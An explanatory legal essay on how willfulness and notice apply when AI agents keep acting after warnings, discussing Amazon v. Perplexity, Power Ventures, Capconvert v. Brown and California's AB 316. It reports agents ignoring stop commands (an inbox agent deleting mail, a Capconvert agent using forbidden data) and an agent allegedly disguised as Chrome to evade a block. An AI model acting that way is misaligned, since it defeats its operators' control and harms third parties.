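# Willfulness and notice when an AI agent keeps acting after a warning

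## The question and the legal terms

In law, wrongdoing is willful if a person intended it, knew about it or, under some statutes, recklessly risked it. Notice is information that the law treats a party as having received, whether or not anyone read it. Both terms matter in a common kind of dispute, where someone carries on after being sent a warning and a court has to decide whether carrying on was willful. Many rules punish a defendant, or increase the punishment, only if the defendant knew of the wrong or ignored a risk of it. Lawyers call the state of mind that a rule requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The phrase comes from criminal law, but civil cases over money and court orders raise the same issue.

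These rules developed around people, who read a letter and then decide what to do next. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one, so it can keep acting after a warning without anyone deciding that it should. If a company starts an agent on Monday and receives a warning on Tuesday, by Thursday the agent may have taken several hundred steps that no employee chose or watched. A court still has to ask what the company knew and intended, even though only software may have acted between the warning and the harm.

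Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a hypothetical in which a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches subordinate agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, because it has no legal personality. The user's request was lawful and general, so it is not evidence that the user knew of the copying or deliberately avoided knowing. Without one of those, it is hard to establish contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability (liability for helping or causing another person's wrong). Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the system's autonomy shields the people around it from liability. Their hypothetical includes no warning, but a letter that named the website and described the copying would supply the specific knowledge missing from the original scenario, provided it reached someone whose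 knowledge counts legally.

### AI agents and the people behind them

Definitions of an AI agent vary. The American National Standards Institute's notice *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act toward specific goals without constant human intervention. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) decline to choose among definitions and apply four working criteria. A product qualifies if it operates with little human oversight, breaks a high-level goal into smaller ones, uses other software to change things in its surroundings, and can handle loosely worded tasks. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls (requests to another program, such as a web browser) without step-by-step instructions, and be able to write to a computer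 as well as read from it.

Staufer and colleagues add that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and don't imply human-like intention. The same caution applies to "read" and "ignore". When an agent reads a notice, the notice's text enters the model's input. Whether anyone then knows the notice's contents is a legal question.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) contrasts the "copilot", a language model that drafts content on request, with the "autopilot", which carries out a whole task. By February 2026, agents could work on their own for hours, writing code, managing email and shopping, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agent supplies more of the plan itself when its instructions are looser. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent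 to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000, and asks whether the agent may use any platform, how often it should check back, and who should be liable when harm occurs.

The word "agent" has an older meaning in law. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, which defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. An AI agent is not a party to such an agreement because current law treats it as a tool, not a person.

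An AI agent has a developer, an operator and a user. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The operator runs the agent for its own purposes and can stop it, and the user gives it a particular task. Someone who runs an agent on a computer at home is both operator and user. Several companies can share the developer's role. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so the company selling an agent often did not build the model inside it. Outsiders can rarely see who fills these roles. Most of the surveyed agents do not identify themselves as AI to third parties by default, and a website owner who notices strange traffic may have to guess whom to warn.

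Much of what a court can learn about an agent's conduct comes from text. The system prompt is a set of standing written instructions that the model receives before any task. The record in *Capconvert v. Brown*, a 2026 trade-secret case in a California federal court, contains what is apparently such a prompt. It includes a prohibition described as "the most important rule you have", and its stated purpose was to keep every agent out of a former employer's files (*a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*, 2026). A log is a time-stamped record of what an agent received, wrote and did. It may include a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts or answers. In the lawyer Ralph Losey's account of a cyberattack by AI agents that involved OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI's investigation drew on more than seven billion logs,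 and the agents left behind commands, messages, credentials and access records (relayed in eDiscovery Today's *Kitchen Sink for August 14*, 2026).

A scheduled job, which programmers often call a "cron" after a scheduling utility, tells a computer to start a program at set times, whether or not anyone is present. Such jobs help explain why an agent can keep acting after being told to stop. Benjamin Brown, the defendant in *Capconvert*, said that after a court order he told his agent "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS", but that it kept using the plaintiff's data through what he described as a leftover background process. According to *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the judge still found that he had violated the order. That exposed him to civil contempt, a court's finding that a party disobeyed its order, which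 courts use to compel obedience or compensate the other side.

A stop command can also fail when no scheduled job is involved. Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, reported that an agent connected to her inbox tried to delete emails despite an instruction to ask first and repeated commands to stop. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the incident to February 23, 2026. Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses earlier text to fit the model's limited working space. She had to terminate the program on the machine that hosted it. A typed "stop" is often just more text for the model to process, but killing the program and deleting any job that would restart it ends the activity.

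### The ladder of mental states

American lawyers usually rank states of mind by the scheme in § 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors, wrote the Code as a template for criminal statutes, and it is not itself law. According to OpenCasebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code recommends that legislatures replace vague words such as "maliciously" with only four terms, listed here from most to least blameworthy: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Civil courts also use these terms. The table adds strict liability, which requires no culpable state of mind, and willful blindness, which courts treat as a substitute for knowledge.

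| State of mind | What the rule asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Was the act or its result the person's conscious object? | A farmer sets fire to stubble in order to burn down the neighbor's barn. |
| Knowledge | Was the person aware of the facts, or practically certain of the result? | A farmer who only wants a clear field lights the stubble, practically certain that the flames will reach the barn. |
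| Recklessness | Did the person consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk? | The farmer sees the wind blowing toward the barn, thinks of the danger and lights the fire anyway. |
| Negligence | Should the person have been aware of such a risk? | The farmer never thinks about the wind, though any reasonable farmer would have. |
| Strict liability | Nothing about state of mind | A bylaw fines every farmer whose fire crosses a boundary, however careful the farmer was. |
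| Willful blindness | Did the person believe a fact highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it? | The farmer thinks a burning ban is almost certainly in force and switches off the radio before the fire bulletin. |

Under the Code, proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of knowledge also proves recklessness. The Code also applies the required state of mind to each material element of an offense separately. This matters for agents because an operator may know that its agent is running but not that the agent is on a website whose owner has forbidden it. Unless the offense provides otherwise, a person who knows the facts can be guilty without knowing that they amount to a crime.

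The Code allows strict liability, meaning guilt without a culpable state of mind, only for minor offenses that it calls violations and for offenses in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a statute with the same four terms, allows it only for violations.

Negligence seems to fit an operator that paid too little attention, but it depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, many of which the user could not foresee. Others are foreseeable, such as opening the mail program, writing the text and pressing send when the task is to send an email. The article expects negligence to matter more as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. A warning letter can give a single operator that knowledge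 at once, making it hard to call the harm it described unforeseeable.

The line between recklessness and negligence differs between criminal and civil law. Under the Code, a person is reckless only if they actually noticed the risk. The usual civil standard, as explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), is objective and also covers a risk so obvious that the person should have known of it. A company whose staff never considered an obvious danger may therefore be reckless in a civil suit but only negligent under the Code.

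In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk. The manufacturer Pentalpha had bought a competitor's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court found that this conduct met both requirements. The Model Penal Code is easier to satisfy on this point because it does not require any act of avoidance. Awareness of a high probability that a fact exists establishes knowledge unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Under *Global-Tech*, an operator that keeps logs and never opens them is not willfully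 blind for that reason alone. A plaintiff would have to show that the operator thought wrongdoing highly probable and then did something to stay ignorant, such as switching off an alert.

### The word "willful"

The Model Penal Code does not treat "willful" as a separate mental state; acting knowingly satisfies a requirement of willfulness unless the statute shows a purpose to require more. Legislatures have also used the word in other senses, from doing an act deliberately to knowing that the act was unlawful. In *Safeco*, the Supreme Court observed that it has generally read the word in civil statutes to cover reckless as well as knowing violations, but has regularly required knowledge in criminal statutes.

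Even within criminal law, the meaning of "willful" varies by offense. For that reason, the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Willfully*, a comment on model jury instructions for the federal courts of the western states, offers no general definition. For failure to pay over employees' payroll taxes, it notes, "willful" means a voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty. For securities fraud, the defendant must have known that the act was wrongful but need not have known that it was unlawful.

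Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute at issue in *Safeco*, a customer's remedies depend on whether a breach was willful. The Act requires insurers to tell customers when a credit report has led to a worse rate. For a negligent breach, the customer can recover actual damages, meaning compensation for proven loss. For a willful breach, the customer may instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and may also receive punitive damages. The Act also has criminal provisions for people who act "knowingly and willfully".

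Two Safeco customers sued for willful breach, so the company's liability to them, and not just the amount it owed, depended on whether it had acted willfully. The Court accepted that Safeco might have broken the Act by misreading it. But the text was unclear and the misreading was not objectively unreasonable, so Safeco had not been reckless and the claim failed.

The legal value of a warning therefore depends on the mental state the statute requires. A warning letter may add little if the statute requires only that the defendant meant to do the act. If the defendant must have known that the act was unlawful, the letter can be the plaintiff's best evidence, especially if it explained why.

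### Five days after a letter

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a company (the operator) runs an agent that collects prices from a retailer's website. On day 0, the operator's legal mailbox receives a cease-and-desist letter from the retailer, which is a private demand to stop, not backed by a court order. On day 1, the agent reads a notice on the site that forbids automated access. The log records the text of the notice, and the agent keeps collecting. On day 2, an engineer at the operator who has not seen the letter types "stop", and the session ends. But a scheduled job starts a new session every night, so the collecting continues until day 5, when somebody finds and deletes the job.

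By the end of the week, the letter is in a mailbox that a company lawyer may not have opened. The notice has passed through software into a log, perhaps without any human seeing it. The engineer knew that the agent was running and wanted it to end, but may not have known that the retailer objected, or that the job existed. To determine a company's state of mind, courts use imputation, which means they treat one person's knowledge as another's, usually an employee's as the employer's. The doctrine fits the lawyer and the engineer, but it is much less clear how it applies to the notice that only the agent read.

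The rule also determines which days count against the operator. If strict liability applies, all the forbidden collecting counts, including any before the letter arrived. Under negligence, the question is whether a reasonable company would have watched its legal mailbox, and whether it would have looked for scheduled jobs after typing "stop". A rule that requires purpose favors the operator from day 2, because the engineer was trying to end the activity. If the rule requires knowledge or recklessness, liability for the last three days may depend on whether the engineer remembered the nightly job and left it alone, or had never heard of it.

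## Whose act it is when an agent acts

Before a court can decide whether a warning made a company's conduct willful, it has to decide attribution, meaning whose conduct it was. Suppose a retailer writes to a software company to object to automated shopping on the retailer's site, and the shopping continues. If the law treats the software company as the shopper, the letter is strong evidence that the company knew it was unwelcome. If the law treats the company's customers as the shoppers, the letter is not evidence of what they knew, because the retailer sent it to someone else.

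*Amazon v. Perplexity* depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers when an AI agent shopped there for a customer. Perplexity AI makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity several times to keep the agent out, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Amazon lost the appeal because the judges thought that the shopper, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers.

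### The warnings and the injunction

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon first objected before Comet's release, when it told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to interact with the Amazon store. In early August 2025, after detecting the Assistant on its site, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents had to operate openly there. In its later cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had refused and had tried to conceal Comet by misidentifying it as Google Chrome. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string, and a distinct label would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it.

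Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19. The complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on September 12 and September 29, sent the cease-and-desist letter on October 31, and sued on November 4. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Amazon argued trespass with code was as unlawful as trespass with a lockpick, and that Perplexity accused Amazon in a blog post of using legal threats to block innovation.

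On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a case is decided. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization because Amazon had refused it, whether or not customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. On that reasoning, the finding depended mostly on Amazon's warnings.

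The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and from creating or taking over accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained and certify that it had done so. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the judge delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court to step in. The Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

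### Why the court said the user did it

When a shopper asks the Assistant to find an item, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser, which runs on the shopper's computer, then sends the resulting request to Amazon and displays the page Amazon returns. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges found the clearest account of this design in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and four other organizations, and thought it consistent with how both companies described their systems.

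A company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information from a protected computer as a result, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon's warnings are evidence on authorization, since anyone who received them would find it hard to believe that Amazon consented. They don't help show who accessed the computer, and the three-judge panel did not go past that question.

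The panel followed the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) and took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one. The statute applies to "whoever" does that, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. It called the Assistant a tool, "however advanced", and held that the shopper entered Amazon's computers with its help.

Calling the Assistant a tool rules out the software but leaves two candidates, the shopper and Perplexity, since either could be described as using the tool. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reproduces the definition of "whoever" that the panel cited, which expressly includes corporations and companies. The path of the requests separated the two candidates. All of the traffic to Amazon came from the shopper's machine, and the panel held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers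 by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime statute failed for the same reason. The panel held that the focus was on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. The state claim looks harder to decide, though, because the statute defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes it. A company whose servers pick each click could fairly be said to cause the resulting access.

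Because the CFAA carries criminal penalties, the panel also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI-assisted browser. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The panel thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, and Amazon's expert could not fully replicate the security risks the company described, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue*. On August 4, 2026, the panel unanimously vacated the injunction and sent the case back to Judge Chesney.

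### What the ruling left open

Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The holding covers "access" under the anti-hacking statutes and applies to this Assistant on the evidence so far. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence) for what the Assistant did. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for a different result if an AI company exercised more control over its agent or if its servers communicated directly with the website. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win.

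MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reported that Amazon petitioned for reconsideration on August 18, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents' access. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to hear the case and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

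*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint, filed on September 21, accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. This is only an allegation, but new evidence about those servers could undermine a ruling that depends on which computer contacted Amazon.

The new complaint also relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Website owners have won on contract claims before. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in favor of the data company hiQ, finding serious questions about whether the CFAA applied to hiQ's collection of public LinkedIn profiles. But as Ropes & Gray point out, the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

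In a contract claim, a plaintiff doesn't need a warning letter to prove a guilty state of mind, because a party can usually breach a contract without knowing it. The plaintiff does need to show that the defendant agreed to the terms. Amazon's customers have plainly agreed to its terms, but it is less clear whether Perplexity has. If only the customers are bound, a website owner might sue for the tort of interfering with a contract, which in California requires that the defendant knew of the contract and intentionally acted to disrupt it. A cease-and-desist letter with the terms attached would be strong evidence of that knowledge.

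Amazon has already started to address shoppers directly. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to the store saw a popup stating that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. If the user is the one accessing the site, the authorization Amazon has to withdraw is the user's.

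### An earlier company that ignored a letter

Ten years before *Perplexity*, the same court decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures* in Facebook's favor. Power ran a site that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In 2008 it ran a promotion that used its members' Facebook accounts to send invitations to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

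The Ninth Circuit accepted that Power may at first have had reason to think its members' consent was enough. After Facebook's letter, Power also needed Facebook's permission and knew it did not have it. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw the visitor out even though the friend consented.

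| | *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Did users consent? | Yes | Yes |
| How did the site owner object? | A cease-and-desist letter and a block on Power's internet address | Repeated contacts, a technical barrier and a cease-and-desist letter |
| What did the company do about the block? | Changed addresses | Allegedly released an update that evaded it |
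| Whose machines contacted the site? | Power's | The user's |
| What did the appeals court conclude? | Power's access was unauthorized after the letter | Perplexity probably did not access the site |

Power and Perplexity behaved in much the same way after being warned, but the panel in *Perplexity* distinguished the earlier case on the ground that Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without going through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray observe that the judges in 2016 concentrated on authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that Power was the one accessing Facebook.

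The technology was more similar in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial-court decision about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The judge found that the extension did not access Meta's servers. The Assistant is more active because it decides where to go next, but the panel thought it resembled the extension in the relevant respect.

*Power Ventures* remains good law, as McCarthy acknowledges with some regret. In the earlier example, an operator's price-collecting agent kept visiting a retailer's site for five days after the operator received a letter. If that agent runs on the operator's own computers and for its own business, there is no separate shopper to hold responsible. Treating the agent as a tool then works against the operator, because the operator is the one using it. A letter can count against that operator as it did against Power,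 depending on whether the retailer's pages were open to the public.

### Was Perplexity the real shopper?

Amazon argued that the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper, a description Perplexity itself had used, and that Perplexity's servers direct what it does. This argument is stronger than the outcome suggests. A shopper may type only that they want a cheap phone charger. Perplexity's computers then direct everything else, including which result to open and which button to press. If a Perplexity employee watched the screenshots and told the shopper's browser where to click, many people would say the employee was using the account. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung similarly suggested that the user could be giving Perplexity the key, and that Perplexity could then be entering Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on choosing the proper analogy, according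 to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

Perplexity preferred to compare the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a user's address and payment details at checkout without Apple being considered the shopper. The panel did not choose between the comparisons. Its critics and supporters have mostly argued about consequences. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two American Civil Liberties Union groups warned that Amazon's reading of the statute would discourage public-interest journalism and research (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the decision because, in his view, it keeps browser makers from being treated as hackers under the statute.

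These replies argue persuasively that a broad criminal statute is dangerous, but they don't really address Amazon's point about control. A rule based only on which computer sent the request gives the same result whether the user approved each click or was asleep. The judges seem to have seen this, since they left open the case of a more autonomous agent. But it is odd for greater autonomy to shift responsibility toward the developer when the "tool" reasoning would apply equally well to a more advanced agent. The user's position is uncomfortable too. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, whose commentary ComplexDiscovery summarizes, predicted that websites would pursue users with demand letters and lawsuits, as the music industry once pursued its own customers.

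Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, thinks a software provider can become the legally relevant actor, but that the point at which this happens is undefined. He points to *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software for buying up concert tickets. As Goldman interprets the murky facts, ticket brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Courts that follow *Perplexity* will have to examine this kind of continuing help, and Goldman expects inconsistent results and expensive defenses.

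### Who makes a copy

Copyright courts have faced the same problem for longer. A company that makes an infringing copy itself can be liable for direct infringement even if it didn't know the copying was unlawful, so the copyright owner doesn't need to show that the company was warned. If the company's customer made the copy, the owner has to rely on secondary liability, which can depend on what the company knew or intended.

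In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*, television networks and film studios sued the cable company Cablevision for direct infringement over a video recorder whose storage was on the company's premises. When a customer at home chose a program and pressed "record", Cablevision's computers stored a copy for that customer. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the copies, because direct infringement requires volitional conduct, roughly an act of will that causes the copy to exist. The court compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers operate its photocopier. It distinguished a request to a human employee, who then decides to operate the copier, from a command to a machine, which carries it out automatically.

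An AI agent doesn't fit either half of that contrast very well, because it is a machine but does more than obey. Someone who presses "record" for a particular film has selected what is copied. In Mukherjee and Chang's hypothetical, the user asked only for a report on market trends, and the system selected the works to copy. The court in *Cablevision* also thought it relevant that the company chose which channels to carry but not which programs appeared on them, unlike a video-on-demand company, which picks the individual titles. A developer whose system picks the titles is closer to the video-on-demand company, although nobody at the developer may have picked any particular title.

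The Supreme Court has since shown that a user's click does not always protect the company. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), Aereo's subscribers chose broadcasts to watch over the internet, and each subscriber's broadcast came through a separate small antenna. The Court held that Aereo itself performed the programs, mainly because its service closely resembled the cable systems Congress had meant to cover.

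The courts in *Cablevision* and *Perplexity* both treated the user as the actor, but for different reasons that could conflict in a later case. In *Cablevision*, all the copying happened on the company's machines, but the user was responsible because the user gave the command. In *Perplexity*, the location of the machine that sent the requests was central to the reasoning. If a developer ran a shopping agent entirely on its own servers, the shopper who commanded each purchase might still be the actor by analogy with *Cablevision*, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Perplexity* would leave the developer exposed to liability.

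### Agency law and vicarious liability

Under the established doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful and knew nothing about them. Applying this doctrine to an operator and its AI agent would make attribution easy. The operator would have to compensate the victim whether or not anyone had sent a warning.

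Vicarious liability holds one party liable for a wrong that another has committed, but software has no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong. A court could treat the agent as if it were an employee and ask whether a person who did the same things would have been liable. The argument for this is that a company should not reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with a program that does the same job. However, operators would then be liable for errors that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. That is close to strict liability, and courts often leave a change of that size to legislatures.

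Kolt uses agency law by analogy to identify problems that arise whenever one party hands work to another. The agent has information that the principal (the person it acts for) lacks, it has discretion over how to carry out the task, it may not serve the principal's interests, and it may delegate to others. He doubts that the usual remedies will transfer easily, because monitoring and incentives designed for people may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

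Some of the doctrines still suggest useful questions about conduct. Actual authority depends on what an agent could reasonably understand the principal to want, so an operator who tells an AI agent to make $1 million by whatever means will struggle to argue that an aggressive method was outside its instructions. Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that an agent may act for the principal. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of its customer service invites that belief. Ratification, which means accepting an act afterward, normally requires knowledge of the important facts, and a warning may supply it. If a retailer describes exactly what an agent took and the operator keeps using the data, the operator appears to have ratified the taking.

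The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* provides a simpler route that needs no analogy, because it treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences for its user are the same as for any other malfunctioning instrument. The operator is therefore the relevant party but is not automatically liable, just as the owner of a car whose brakes fail may have been negligent or may have had the brakes checked the day before.

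A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that the airline accepted claims for a bereavement discount after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, too, the judge held the person who ran the agent responsible for violating a court order.

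Under ordinary agency law, a company that supplies software can also be the agent of a company that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a California federal judge allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applicants for employers. The applicant had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent under the federal discrimination statutes. Because the alleged agent was Workday itself, the court did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. The rules of imputation then determine whether one company's knowledge counts as the other's.

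### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not raise as a defense that the artificial intelligence caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its definition of artificial intelligence covers systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs.

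The section expressly preserves other defenses, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. It does not create a new right to sue or make everything an agent does the operator's act. A plaintiff in a negligence case still has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm. If the claim requires knowledge or intent, the plaintiff has to prove that too.

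AB 316 would therefore have helped Amazon little. As a state statute, it cannot change what "access" means in a federal one. Perplexity successfully argued that the shopper, not Perplexity, had used the Assistant to enter the site. AB 316 leaves defendants free to attribute an act to someone else, so even on the California claim, Perplexity did not need to argue that the Assistant had acted autonomously.

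AB 316 would matter more to the operator of the price-collecting agent. If the operator were sued under California law for harm the agent caused after the engineer typed "stop", it could not defend itself by saying that the agent had carried on by itself. It could still argue that nobody at the company knew about the nightly job. If knowledge is an element of the claim, the plaintiff has to prove it, and AB 316 does not remove that burden. A plaintiff may well try to exclude the argument anyway, because it looks like a plea of autonomy in different words.

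## What counts as a warning

Once a court has attributed an agent's conduct to a company, it examines who sent the warning, what it contained, how it was delivered and when it arrived. A retailer might object to a price-collecting agent by sending its operator a lawyer's letter, refusing the agent's connection or putting a line of text at the foot of a web page. These warnings differ in legal force because a different rule applies to each kind. The table ranks the common forms, roughly from strongest to weakest.

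| Form of warning | Rule that gives it effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | The court's power to punish contempt | Disobedience is itself a wrong |
| Statutory notice | A statute that prescribes the contents and the consequence | The recipient may lose a defense by ignoring it |
| Regulator's notice | The agency's own statute | Can establish the knowledge needed for a penalty |
| Opt-out reply | Consumer-protection statutes | Can make further calls or messages unlawful |
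| Cease-and-desist letter | No rule of its own | Evidence of knowledge; may withdraw permission |
| Technical block | Anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law | Getting around it may be unlawful |
| Robots.txt file | No settled rule | A request, and possibly evidence of notice |
| Text on a page | Contract law | Binds a visitor who had notice of it and agreed |

Even a one-word opt-out reply ranks above a lawyer's letter as a warning, because a statute gives the reply legal effect. A cease-and-desist letter mostly serves as evidence of what the recipient knew. If access depends on the owner's permission, the letter can also withdraw that permission, as Facebook's did in *Power Ventures*.

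The effect of a regulator's notice depends on the statute, whether the notice comes from the police to a driverless-car company or from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly uses a practice the agency has already ruled unlawful in a case against someone else. It sends companies notices of those earlier rulings so that they can't claim ignorance.

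### What a statutory notice must contain

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) defines a warning in unusual detail. Section 512 gives companies that host other people's material a safe harbor, meaning protection from damages, if they meet certain conditions. One is that they act "expeditiously" to remove material after a proper takedown notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the notice must contain substantially the following:

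- the signature of the copyright owner or someone authorized to act for the owner
- the copyrighted work
- the infringing material, with enough information to find it
- the sender's contact details
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner

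A notice that falls substantially short of the statute's requirements does not count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. Notices go to the host's "designated agent", here a contact point for complaints, which each host that wants the safe harbor must register in a public database. How quickly a host must act to be "expeditious" depends on its type and size.

An operator whose own agent copies photographs is not hosting them for someone else, so it probably cannot use this safe harbor. A takedown notice sent to that operator works like an ordinary letter. The contents required in a takedown notice are still a good model for a warning, because they let the recipient find the conduct, check the claim and reply. But there is no equivalent public database of addresses for operators of AI agents, so a retailer may write to the developer, whose name it knows, instead of the operator.

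### Specific and general notice

In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), film, television and sports companies sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that a general awareness of infringement would not disqualify YouTube from the safe harbor. YouTube had to know or be aware of specific infringing activity, because a company can remove material quickly only if it knows what to remove. The court still sent the case back, since a jury could find that YouTube had such knowledge about particular clips.

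Similar reasoning applies outside the safe harbor. If a retailer writes only that "your agent breaks our rules", an operator with a dozen agents can plausibly reply that it did not know what to change. When the notice gives the account, pages and times, an engineer can look for the matching log entries, so the operator has few innocent explanations if the agent continues.

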